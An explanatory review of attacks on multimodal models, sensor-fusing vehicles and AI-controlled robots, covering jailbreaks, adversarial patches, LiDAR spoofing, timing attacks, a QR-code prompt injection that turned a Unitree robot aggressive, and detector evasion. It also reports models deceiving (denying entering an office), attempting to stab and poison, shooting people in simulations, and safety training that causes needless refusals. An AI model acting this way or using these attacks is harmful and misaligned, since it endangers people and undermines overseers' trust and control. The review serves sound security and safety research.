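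The averages are hard to interpret because there is no plain-text baseline for the two closed models. They also include financial and legal advice, where the rates on GPT-5.6 were 60% and 56%. Cui and colleagues excluded those topics from one of their own test sets because models can reasonably differ on what counts as harmful. But the rate for malware was 44%, so the earlier failures are no longer a good reason to assume that optimised images can't work on closed models.

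### Reliability without an attacker

Models can also give false or harmful answers when nobody is trying to trick them. MultiTrust-X, a benchmark by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, covers both ordinary use and attacks. It has 32 tasks in five areas and converts the results to scores from 0 to 100:

| Area | Examples of what the tasks measure |
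|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Recognising and locating objects, reasoning about a scene, resisting misleading text or pictures |
| Robustness | Handling unusual image styles and adversarial examples |
| Safety | Avoiding toxic answers and resisting jailbreaks |
| Fairness | Avoiding stereotypes and biased preferences |
| Privacy | Recognising private information and refusing to reveal it |

Some tasks have a correct answer, and others are scored by how often the model refuses or by another model's grade of the response. The researchers tested 30 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

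The truthfulness tasks concern hallucination, in which a model describes something that isn't in the image. Gemini Pro scored 80.8% at recognising objects but only 8% at locating them. A model should also decline questions that can't be answered from the image. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests this with false premises, vague descriptions and questions that depend on missing context.

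MultiTrust-X also measures whether adding vision makes the underlying language model less trustworthy. One possible cause is that multimodal training weakens the model's existing safety training. MiniGPT-4-L2 refused 79.5% of harmful requests written in images, while mPLUG-Owl2, which also builds on Llama 2, refused only 14.5%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as evidence of this weakening, though the two models may differ in other ways.

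Adding a picture to a text task can also change the answer. In one test, researchers gave models a list of passwords, told them to keep it private and then asked for one of the passwords. MiniGPT-4-L2 refused every time without a picture, 67% of the time with an irrelevant picture and 24% of the time with a relevant one. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Pictures can also make models more cautious. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding a blank image raised Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate from 76.9% to 92.5% for harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% for harmless ones. Extra text raised the rate for harmless requests to 29.6%. Irrelevant input can therefore shift refusals in either direction, depending on the model and the task.

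### Recognising a risky scene

A model that helps keep people or information safe has to recognise a risk and say what it is and where. *SpatialTrust* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 edited images of people logging into a computer, as seen by the computer's camera. A phone pointed at the scene is a direct risk to the information on the computer, while an open doorway that someone could look through is an indirect one.

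| Model | Detects that a risk exists | Identifies direct / indirect risks | Explains direct / indirect risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 26.1% / 5.8% | 24.4% / 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.4% | 40.8% / 12.4% | 38.9% / 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 67.4% | 39.2% / 28.7% | 25.7% / 22.9% |

Even the detection scores are less impressive than they look, because 391 of the 577 images contain a risk and a model that always answered "yes" would score 67.8%.

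The other scores also require the model to draw a box around any risk it reports. The area where its box overlaps the correct one must be more than half the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size narrowly fails if it is a third of its width too far to one side. If the model names a risk that isn't there, it scores zero for that question.

Poorly placed boxes can't explain all the errors, though. There are 357 images with no direct risk and 297 with no indirect risk, and for these the answer "none" earns full marks without a box. Always answering "none" would therefore score 61.9% for identifying direct risks and 51.5% for indirect ones, well above every model in the table. GPT-5.4 scored 5.8% on indirect risks, so it must have answered incorrectly for at least 88% of the images that had none. Reporting risks that aren't there seems to be as serious a problem as missing real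 ones.

Lu and colleagues reduced such errors by having Qwen3-VL-30B choose its answers, delete any risk it couldn't support from the image, and then write explanations. The model's overall score rose from 36.8% to 41.1%, but detection fell slightly.

### Training, filters and needless refusals

Safety training with images can greatly reduce jailbreaks. In MultiTrust-X, the jailbreak resistance score of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 37 to 98 after training that included about 2,000 image-based safety examples, mostly refusals. But its two truthfulness scores fell from 54 to 48 and from 48 to 39, and it often began its answers with an apology even on low-risk tasks. Adding up to 15,000 ordinary examples recovered only part of the lost ability.

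Training the model to reason about the risk before answering worked better than training it to refuse directly. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same safety data to include this reasoning and trained the model on it without any ordinary examples. The model scored 70 instead of 66 on basic image understanding, and its resistance to jailbreaks stayed near 99%. Another method, ETA, checks for risks and corrects answers without retraining the model. It raised resistance to one group of multimodal jailbreaks from 22% to 68% with little loss of general ability.

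Filters can check the input, the output or both. Chen and colleagues found that simple measures of how much detail an image contains couldn't reliably separate attack images from ordinary photographs. Checking the output is more promising, because even a request hidden in symbols usually leads to an answer in plain language. A small text classifier flagged most of the harmful answers to the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals. But it could miss an answer such as "yes, connect those two", which may be dangerous only alongside the picture. A multimodal filter can examine both the answer and the picture.

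Such a filter also has to recognise harmless combinations that look suspicious. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tests this with 296 pairs of images and text, including violent idioms, professional jargon and questions about sensitive history. When real attacks are rare, wrongly blocked pictures can far outnumber them. If one in a thousand pictures sent to the delivery company is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures will block about ten of them for every harmful one it could stop.

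## Does combining sensors make a system harder to fool?

A sticker that fools a camera hardly affects a LiDAR, and a false laser echo doesn't appear in a camera image, so a vehicle with both sensors could detect either attack by comparing their readings. Sensor fusion combines the data or conclusions of several sensors into one estimate, and engineers often rely on it for security as well as accuracy.

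Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Sixteen of the studies proposed a defence that relies on several sensors, often without testing it. The attacker altered the input to a sensor in 41 studies and targeted fusion, the step that combines the sensors' data, in only six. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, also name fragile fusion as an overlooked problem.

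### Raw data, features or decisions

Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed sensor data. For example, software projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image, attaches the colour or label at that spot, and passes the points to one detector. This depends on the calibration, which records where each sensor sits and which way it points, and on the timestamps that match an image to a scan. An attacker can falsify the calibration, the timestamps or the measurements.

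In mid-level fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features (learned vectors), and another network merges them. Training determines how much the merged result depends on each sensor. If one sensor is nearly always more informative than the others, the network may learn to rely on it almost entirely. An attacker then needs to fool only that sensor. Someone with access to the training data could also plant a hidden trigger.

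In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and software matches their detections. For example, the software might project a LiDAR box onto the camera image and treat it as the same object as a camera box if the two overlap enough. An attacker can deceive the detectors one by one, or shift a box far enough for the match to fail. But the matching rule is ordinary software, so engineers can read and test it.

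### What a second sensor adds

Suppose an attacker tries to fool both the camera and the LiDAR, and succeeds against each independently with probability 0.1. If the vehicle reacts whenever either sensor reports an object, the attacker can create a phantom object by fooling at least one sensor, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. To hide a real object, the attacker must fool both, which has a probability of 0.1² = 0.01. If the vehicle reacts only when both sensors report an object, the two probabilities swap.

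Adding a second sensor therefore makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. A delivery vehicle that reacts to either sensor is less likely to hit someone but easier to immobilise. With three sensors and a majority vote, each attack succeeds with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single sensor.

All of these figures assume independence. If the two successes have a correlation of r, the probability that both sensors fail together is 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9:

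| Rule | Attack | Independent (r = 0) | Partly linked (r = 0.5) | Always together (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either report is enough | Phantom object | 0.19 | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Either report is enough | Hidden object | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Both must agree | Phantom object | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Both must agree | Hidden object | 0.19 | 0.145 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the second sensor makes no difference. If an attack has a 5% chance of fooling every sensor at once, its success rate can't fall below 5%, however many sensors the system has.

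It is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in many accidents, such as mud on a lens, but not in an attack, because an attacker can look for a method that works on all the sensors together.

### When one sensor dominates

Many systems that combine sensors rely on some more than others. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera-radar systems by simulating attacks on recorded drives, altering one sensor's data at a time. Eight perturbations changed the camera image (three kinds of blur, four of motion blur and a lens distortion), and three changed the radar data (wrong distances, added points and missing points).

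The table compares the effects of the strongest vertical motion blur and the largest radar distance error (200%). It shows the change in mean average precision for the two object detectors and the change in average error for the three systems that estimate depth.

| System | Task | Camera attack | Radar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection | Precision −25% | Precision −4% |
| CRN | Detection | Precision −25% | Precision −8% |
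| RC-PDA | Depth | Error +116% and +175% (two versions) | Error +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth | Error +412% | Error +13% |
| DORN | Depth | Error +333% | Error +17% |

Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors commonly look for objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one. The software therefore discards a phantom that exists only in the radar data. This arrangement resists radar attacks mainly because it makes limited use of the radar, which also means the radar can do little to help detect an object that the camera has missed.

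The 25% loss may understate the damage to the detectors. The researchers altered images from only the front camera, one of six in the dataset. Under nearly all the strongest camera attacks, both detectors kept about three quarters of their original score, as one would expect if detection had largely failed in the front view and the other five views were intact. The perturbations were also generic, so one designed for a particular system could do more harm. The study included no camera-only versions for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much protection the radar added.

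### Correct data at the wrong time

A camera typically records 30 to 60 images a second and a LiDAR makes 10 to 20 scans, so fusion software pairs an image with a scan whose timestamp is close enough. The DejaVu attack makes an old scan look new without changing its measurements. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harm this does.

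Delaying the LiDAR by one frame, about a tenth of a second, cut the car detection score of the fusion model MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 on the KITTI dataset of recorded drives. The pedestrian score fell from 87.6 to 34.2. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference, so this model relies mainly on the LiDAR.

Despite the drop for cars, the detector may still have found them. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If it is 4 metres long, its old and new positions share only 2.6 of the 5.4 metres they cover together, or 48%, so a box drawn in the old position can fail the test. An error of 1.4 metres still matters in deciding whether a vehicle should pull out.

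On the nuScenes dataset, the newer model BEVFusion scored 88.8 for cars without an attack, 30.5 with the LiDAR one frame late, and 9.6 with both sensors one frame late. In the last case, the camera and LiDAR data match, but both are out of date. A tracking model, which follows objects from frame to frame, depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay lowered its main accuracy score by 73%.

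Shahriar and colleagues also built a small test network with real automotive networking hardware and replayed recordings through it. When they took over its reference clock, the software paired images and scans from different moments. In a driving simulator, replayed LiDAR scans made the driving software Autoware collide head-on with a truck and brake for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a physical vehicle. The attacker must first get into the vehicle's internal network, which is much harder than putting up a sticker. Signed timestamps and sequence numbers would make old scans harder to pass off as new, but they wouldn't stop someone who controls the computer that signs them.

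### False data that agree

Fusing camera and LiDAR data helps against simple LiDAR spoofing. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that phantom objects placed without regard to the camera succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. They then designed an attack that takes the camera into account.

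A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance. In simplified form, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

f × X ÷ Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A point 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead therefore lands on the same pixel as one 1 metre to the side and 10 metres ahead. The camera's box around a car fits anything in a widening region of space, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and runs through the car and beyond.

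In the frustum attack, the attacker injects false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, either in front of the car or behind it. The image shows a car in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree. The attack can create a phantom car, hide the real one or shift its apparent position. All eight algorithms the researchers tested were vulnerable, including the five that combine camera and LiDAR. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the real car is, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car.

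Most of this evidence is simulated. The study covers more than 75 million attack scenarios, and it measured the effects on driving by running the Baidu Apollo software in a simulator. A test with real spoofing hardware showed only that the attack is feasible. The attack also requires placing points at chosen positions, which Sato and colleagues later managed on only one of nine LiDARs.

A car's apparent size offers a partial defence against false distance readings. A car 10 metres away should look twice as wide as the same car 20 metres away, so a large shift in its reported distance would be suspicious. But changing the reported distance from 40 metres to 36 increases the expected width by only 11%, a difference that could be explained by a different model of car.

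An attacker could also fake both the camera and LiDAR data. Khan and Hasan (*Cross-Modal Phantom*, 2026) simulated an infrared projector that puts a false object in the camera image and a spoofer that adds matching LiDAR points. They inserted phantom cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes, and the detector accepted the phantoms in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

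This is weaker evidence against fusion than it seems. Khan and Hasan built the phantoms from real objects in other scenes, so they assumed that the attacker can imitate both signals almost perfectly. Their detector was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues class as LiDAR-only. Khan and Hasan describe their version as part of an early-fusion system, but they don't report how often the LiDAR points would have succeeded without the image, so it isn't clear that the camera contributed anything. Nobody has yet shown this coordinated attack with physical equipment, which would have to keep both signals aligned as the vehicle moves.

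A single physical object avoids the alignment problem because its shape and material affect every sensor at once. Khan and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Cao and others, who designed an object to escape detection by both camera and LiDAR, and a 2024 attack by Zhu and others, who used objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. The 2024 study included physical tests. Both attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the target models, so an attacker without it would find them harder than the results suggest. These objects are still the clearest violation of the independence assumption, because the same object causes every sensor's error.

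### Consistency checks, weights and fallback

A consistency check measures how far two sensors disagree, allowing for their normal uncertainty. For the distance to an object, Zhou and colleagues suggest

disagreement = |d₁ − d₂| ÷ (s₁ + s₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances and s₁ and s₂ their uncertainties. Suppose the camera estimates 40 metres, give or take 4, and the radar is accurate to half a metre. A radar reading of 20 metres gives a disagreement of 4.4, which should raise an alarm. A reading of 36 metres gives 0.9, which looks normal. An attacker can therefore get past the check by moving an object only slightly, or by making both sensors report the same false distance.

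Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector on the normal similarity between camera and LiDAR features over three consecutive messages. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 97% and 99% on the two datasets when the delay was constant, but 92% and 88% when the delay varied at random, because some delays left the data looking normal. Even the better scores may not be enough for a vehicle. At ten checks a second, a 1% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

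A disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. One way to find out is to predict the scene from the previous few moments and check which sensor's data doesn't match the prediction. If a parked van disappears from the image between two frames but stays in the radar data, the camera is more likely to be wrong. An attacker who changes the data gradually would be harder to catch this way.

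Once the system suspects a sensor, it can give that sensor less weight. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with unrelated errors, and the average squared error of each is 1. A plain average of the two has an error of 0.5. If an attacker raises one sensor's error to 100 and the weights stay equal, the error becomes 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 25.25, about 25 times worse than using the other sensor alone. Neogi (2025), in *TriFusion-AE*, gives the best weight for the first sensor as

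V₂ ÷ (V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the two squared errors. In the example, the attacked sensor would get a weight of about 1%, and the combined error would fall to 0.99. The difficulty is that the system has to know that V₁ has risen, and a spoofed sensor may report its false data with full confidence.

The formula implies that the best combination always beats LiDAR alone, but only if the sensors' errors are uncorrelated. With two equally accurate sensors and a correlation of 0.8, the best average still has 90% of a single sensor's error. Neogi's own small experiment didn't match the theory. The model used depth estimates from images and a text description to repair corrupted LiDAR data. Its error was about 32% higher than a LiDAR-only model's under the mildest perturbations, and 63% lower under the strongest setting of an iterative attack. However, the attack started each value at a random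 point up to 70 away from the original, and its 40 steps of 0.01 could then move the value by at most 0.4, so this result mostly measures resistance to random noise.

If a sensor becomes useless, the vehicle can fall back on the others. But a network that always had both inputs in training may do badly when one is missing. Zhou and colleagues recommend training with some inputs missing and keeping separate routes to a prediction, although they haven't tested their design. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a vehicle with little confidence in its perception should slow down and leave more space.

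Fallback can also help an attacker. If the vehicle stops when its sensors disagree, an attacker who can cause a disagreement can easily take it out of service. An attacker who can disable the radar may force the system to rely on a camera they have already fooled. The most useful checks probably come from sensors the attacker can't interfere with, such as inertial sensors, which can expose a false LiDAR position. Adding a second camera behind the same windscreen would help much less.

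### Checking agreement between image and text

A model that takes images and text faces a similar problem, because an attacker can split a harmful request between the two so that each part looks harmless. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, look for signs of this in the model's predictions. Their method, FlowGuard, runs the model three times: with the text alone (T), with the image and a neutral request to describe it (I), and with the original text and image together (B). Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer, and T, I and B refer to these three sets of probabilities.

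FlowGuard calculates four numbers from them, loosely based on the distinction between redundant, unique and synergistic information:

- **Influence of the image:** the divergence of B from T, which is large if adding the image changes the prediction a lot.
- **Influence of the text:** the divergence of B from I.
- **Redundancy:** 1 minus a measure of the difference between T and I, so it is high when the two agree.
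- **Synergy:** [H(T) + H(I)] ÷ 2 − H(B), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Synergy is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is, on average, with only one. The researchers fitted an anomaly detector to these numbers for 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions, without showing it any attacks. If a new input looks unusual, FlowGuard blocks the answer.

The strongest attacks on the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded on more than 90% of harmful requests without a defence. With FlowGuard, no attack succeeded on more than 14.2%. FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. It also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, where the researchers could see only some of the probabilities and the average attack success rate was 10.4%.

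Agreement between image and text was a poor warning sign by itself. Redundancy alone did worse than guessing on one set of attacks that split the harmful content between image and text, while synergy alone worked well on all three attack sets. This fits the evidence from vehicles, where an attacker can make the sensors agree.

Yeon and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They optimised an image and a text separately so that each pushed the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". This pair succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. Both inputs made the model favour the same first words, but the rest of its probabilities still looked abnormal.

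In a harder test, the attacker knew how FlowGuard works and tried to keep its four numbers close to normal. When the attacker made no such effort, 94.5% of attacks produced a harmful answer before any blocking, and the detector separated attacks from harmless inputs almost perfectly. With moderate effort, 42.1% of attacks produced a harmful answer, and the chance that the detector rated an attack as more suspicious than a harmless input fell to 78%. With the greatest effort, the detector performed close to chance, but only 6.8% of attacks produced a harmful answer.

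The attacker therefore had to give up some success to avoid detection. But the researchers tested only four levels of effort, and the attacker tried to match the average of normal inputs rather than directly lower the detector's score. A more precise attack might achieve a better balance between success and stealth.

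## What changes when the model controls a robot or a vehicle?

When a model that controls a robot misreads an image, the motors act on the mistake within a fraction of a second, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. The robot's next camera image shows the result, and the model has to choose its next movement from there.

### From an image to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", and returns a movement. For a typical robot arm, the movement is seven numbers. Three give how far the gripper moves in each direction, three give its rotation, and one opens or closes it. Some models produce these numbers as tokens, much as a language model produces words, while others return a short series of movements at once.

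Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe the process with two equations:

aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).

The model f first turns the image xₜ and the instruction l into an action aₜ. The physical world T then turns that action and the current state sₜ (the positions of the arm and the objects) into a new state. The camera records the new state, and the loop starts again. In the simulated tasks, the robot had up to 520 steps to finish.

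A small error can therefore disappear or grow. Suppose the gripper is eₜ millimetres off course at step t, and

eₜ₊₁ = k × eₜ + b,

where b is the new error at each step and k is the share of the old error that remains. Let b be 1 mm. If the robot corrects half of its error each time (k = 0.5), the gripper never gets more than 2 mm off course. If it corrects nothing (k = 1), it is 50 mm off after 50 steps, and if each error makes the next movement slightly worse (k = 1.05), it is about 209 mm off. A value above 1 is plausible once the arm reaches a position that was rare in the training data. An adversarial patch that stays in view can add a new error at every step.

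A conventional driving system divides the work among modules. Perception finds objects, localisation estimates the vehicle's position, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. The modules exchange explicit data, such as a box with a position and a speed, so ordinary software can check for errors and reject, for example, a car that seems to jump 10 metres between two frames. A vision-language-action model usually provides no such list of objects, so engineers mostly have to check the input image and the output movement.

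### Printed patches and real arms

Wang and colleagues study an attacker who can put one printed patch in the robot's view but can't change the model, the instruction or the controller. The attacker sees only the first few dozen steps of a task and can't change the patch after that. They also need some inside knowledge of the model, including which parts of the image it gives the most weight. The attack places the patch in one of those parts and optimises it to shift the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. In one set of simulated tasks, the patch usually changed the arm's direction by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as it appeared.

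For the physical test, the researchers mounted an 18 × 18 cm printed patch facing the robot's overhead camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These drops are much too large to be due to chance. But the researchers didn't repeat the physical test with an ordinary picture in the same place, so some of the effect may have come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

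*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, but only in simulation. Its method, DURA, uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. With white-box access to OpenVLA, a widely used open model, the attack success rate was 100%. With black-box access, it was 86.0% for patches developed on a model trained in the simulator and 79.3% for patches developed on a model trained on recordings of real robots.

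Han and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attack, including tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. The table shows the failure rates for the four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | No patch | Ordinary picture | Black-box patch, simulator-trained model | Black-box patch, model trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27% | 100% | 97% |
| Object | 11.6% | 38% | 96% | 70% |
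| Goal | 20.8% | 26% | 68% | 76% |
| Long | 46.3% | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| Average | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 79.3% |

The robot failed 23.5% of tasks without an attack, and an ordinary picture raised this to 39.5%. The optimised patches therefore added about 47 and 40 percentage points in the black-box tests, and 60.5 in the white-box test. On the long tasks, the black-box patches raised the failure rate by only 7 to 13 points more than an ordinary picture did.

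Still, the attack caused failures beyond the baseline rate. A second model, π₀-FAST, failed 20.8% of tasks with an ordinary picture in view and 100% with a DURA patch, even in the black-box test. Han and colleagues also measured how often the arm made the movement the attacker had chosen, such as staying still. On OpenVLA, it did so in 82.0% of steps with a white-box patch and 67.3% with a black-box patch, compared with 25.0% without a patch. These rates are better evidence of control than the failure rate, because a patch can make a robot fail without making it move as the attacker chose.

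The researchers also printed a patch and showed it to a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They demonstrated this on only one task and reported no success rate. The black-box method used about 200,000 queries per patch by default, so an attacker would probably need their own copy of the model.

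*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial object, a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm, optimised to disrupt many tasks and two models, Pi0 and RDT. In simulation, the ball lowered average success rates by 31 to 40 percentage points. In cluttered scenes, success fell from only about a third of tasks to about 2%. On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for Pi0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT.

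In simulation, the ball lowered success by only 14 to 19 points when it was visible to one camera instead of all three. Yang and colleagues did not report a test with a plain ball, and the results with ordinary pictures suggest that a plain ball might also have caused some of the failures.

### Taking over a robot with words

An attacker may not need an optimised pattern if the robot follows instructions it sees or hears. At the Black Hat security conference in August, a team called BT6 demonstrated this on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team used only the robot's camera and microphone and did not need to steal a password or change the firmware. One QR code contained instructions to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. In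 another test, phrases spoken nearby made the robot's behaviour more aggressive.

BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules, it may treat the attacker as its operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. The third is especially dangerous if the operator's stop command goes through the same model. The firmware also contained a function named "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Antipov's account gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

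Taking over the model can also give an attacker control of the computer it runs on. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe using prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's robots to run their own code with full administrator rights. They also found flaws in the robots' radio links and a flaw in the cloud service that let them take over any internet-connected G1, a humanoid robot. With full control of the main computer, an attacker could probably switch off any safety software running on it.

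### Do models refuse dangerous physical tasks?

The person giving the instructions may also want the robot to do harm. In September, the research group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision-language-action model MolmoAct2) controlled real two-armed robots and received five dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty came from one model on one task, leaving two in the other 280 trials. If Robocurve divided the trials equally, each model received each request 20 times, so that model refused that task every time.

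*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes a test in which researchers made requests that included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals, without using jailbreaks. The 97% can't be the average for the whole test, because 22 refusals in 300 trials leave at most 278 attempts, or 93%. It is presumably the rate for the model that attempted the most tasks. An attempt also isn't completed harm, and a model that stabs a doll might still refuse to hurt a child.

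Vision-language-action models may need different safety training from chatbots. A model that outputs only movements can't explain a refusal in words, although it could learn to stay still. General-purpose models such as Claude can refuse in words, but they also have to recognise when a series of small movements adds up to something dangerous.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenarios were described in text. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios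 to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often these failures would happen in a home.

Results can also differ greatly between models. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put five models in control of an armed delivery robot in a simulation. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and continued with its delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon fired at a man who was assaulting a warehouse employee in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. This is encouraging, but 30 runs of a scene without a shooting are still compatible with a shooting rate of almost 10% in that scene, at 95% confidence.

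### From a false reading to a collision

Most attacks on vehicles target a component, such as an object detector, and the error has to pass through several more modules before anyone gets hurt. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and drew up a graph for each attack, showing how one error leads to the next and under what conditions. The table follows an attack that uses false laser pulses to hide an object from a vehicle's LiDAR:

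| Stage | What goes wrong | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The object's points disappear or scatter | The attack works on this LiDAR, and the attacker can keep aiming at it |
| Detection | The LiDAR detector misses the object | Too few correct points remain |
| Fusion | The combined estimate also misses the object | The LiDAR data outweighs the camera and radar data |
| Tracking | The system loses the object | The error lasts for many scans in a row, because tracking software tolerates brief gaps |
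| Planning | The planned path leads through the object | The object is close and in the vehicle's way |
| Control | The vehicle hits the object | The vehicle is moving and doesn't brake or turn in time |

Suppose the attack hides the object's points every time, and each of the remaining five conditions holds with probability 0.8 when the previous ones do. The probability of a collision is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but testing only the sensor would show a 100% attack success rate. A system that combines sensors would often stop the attack at the third stage, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against such a system.

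Complete driving systems also contain simple rules that can stop an attack. Some researchers have caused prediction models to forecast that a parked car will start moving, so that the vehicle brakes for it. Baidu's Apollo driving software may not run the prediction model for an object that moves too slowly, in which case the attack would fail. Apollo also uses one vulnerable prediction model only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes.

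Later modules can also make an error more dangerous. An attacker who wants a vehicle to brake hard could inject a phantom car into its LiDAR data. A convincing phantom is difficult to create within 5 metres of the vehicle but easier further away. If the phantom moves consistently for long enough, the tracking software classifies it as a car, and the prediction software may predict that it will cut in front of the vehicle. The vehicle then brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Whether the braking hurts anyone depends on the passengers and on how closely the next vehicle is following.

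Zhang, Luo and colleagues also simulated three such effects with recorded drives. When they switched a car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's history, and the system stopped predicting its path. Delaying the LiDAR data by a second made a detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Shifting the vehicle's own estimated position by less than a metre made another car appear about to accelerate towards it. No vehicle acted on these errors, so the simulations don't show that an accident would follow. However, testing the object detector alone would miss the first and third effects.

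Their analysis doesn't cover vehicles in which one model does everything from perception to steering. Such a vehicle may have no separate tracking software to filter out a brief error, so an attacker might have fewer conditions to meet. A wrong movement still causes harm only if someone or something is in its path. Likewise, in the patch experiments, a robot that failed to put a bottle into a pot may have harmlessly left it on the table.

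### Limits that don't depend on the model

A speed limit works best in a separate controller that the model can't change. If the model commands 2 metres per second and the limit is 0.5, the controller sends 0.5 to the motors. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so the limit reduces the energy to a sixteenth. The same controller can limit the force of the motors and stop the arm when it meets unexpected resistance. But a force that is safe for a blunt gripper may be dangerous when the gripper is holding a knife. A push of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 0.05 newtons per square millimetre. The same push through a knife tip with an area of one square millimetre gives a pressure a thousand times higher.

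Factories have long kept people away from fast robots with fences and gates that cut the power when someone opens them. This doesn't work for a robot that has to share a space with people. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, covers the two cases separately. A robot working near people can use a separate sensor to measure their distance and stop before they reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

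vₚ × (tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ × tᵣ + d,

where vₚ is the person's speed, vᵣ is the robot's speed, tᵣ is the system's reaction time, tₛ is the stopping time and d is the distance the robot travels while braking. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second, it reacts in 0.1 seconds and it needs 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop, the minimum distance is 0.89 metres. Engineers would add a margin for measurement errors.

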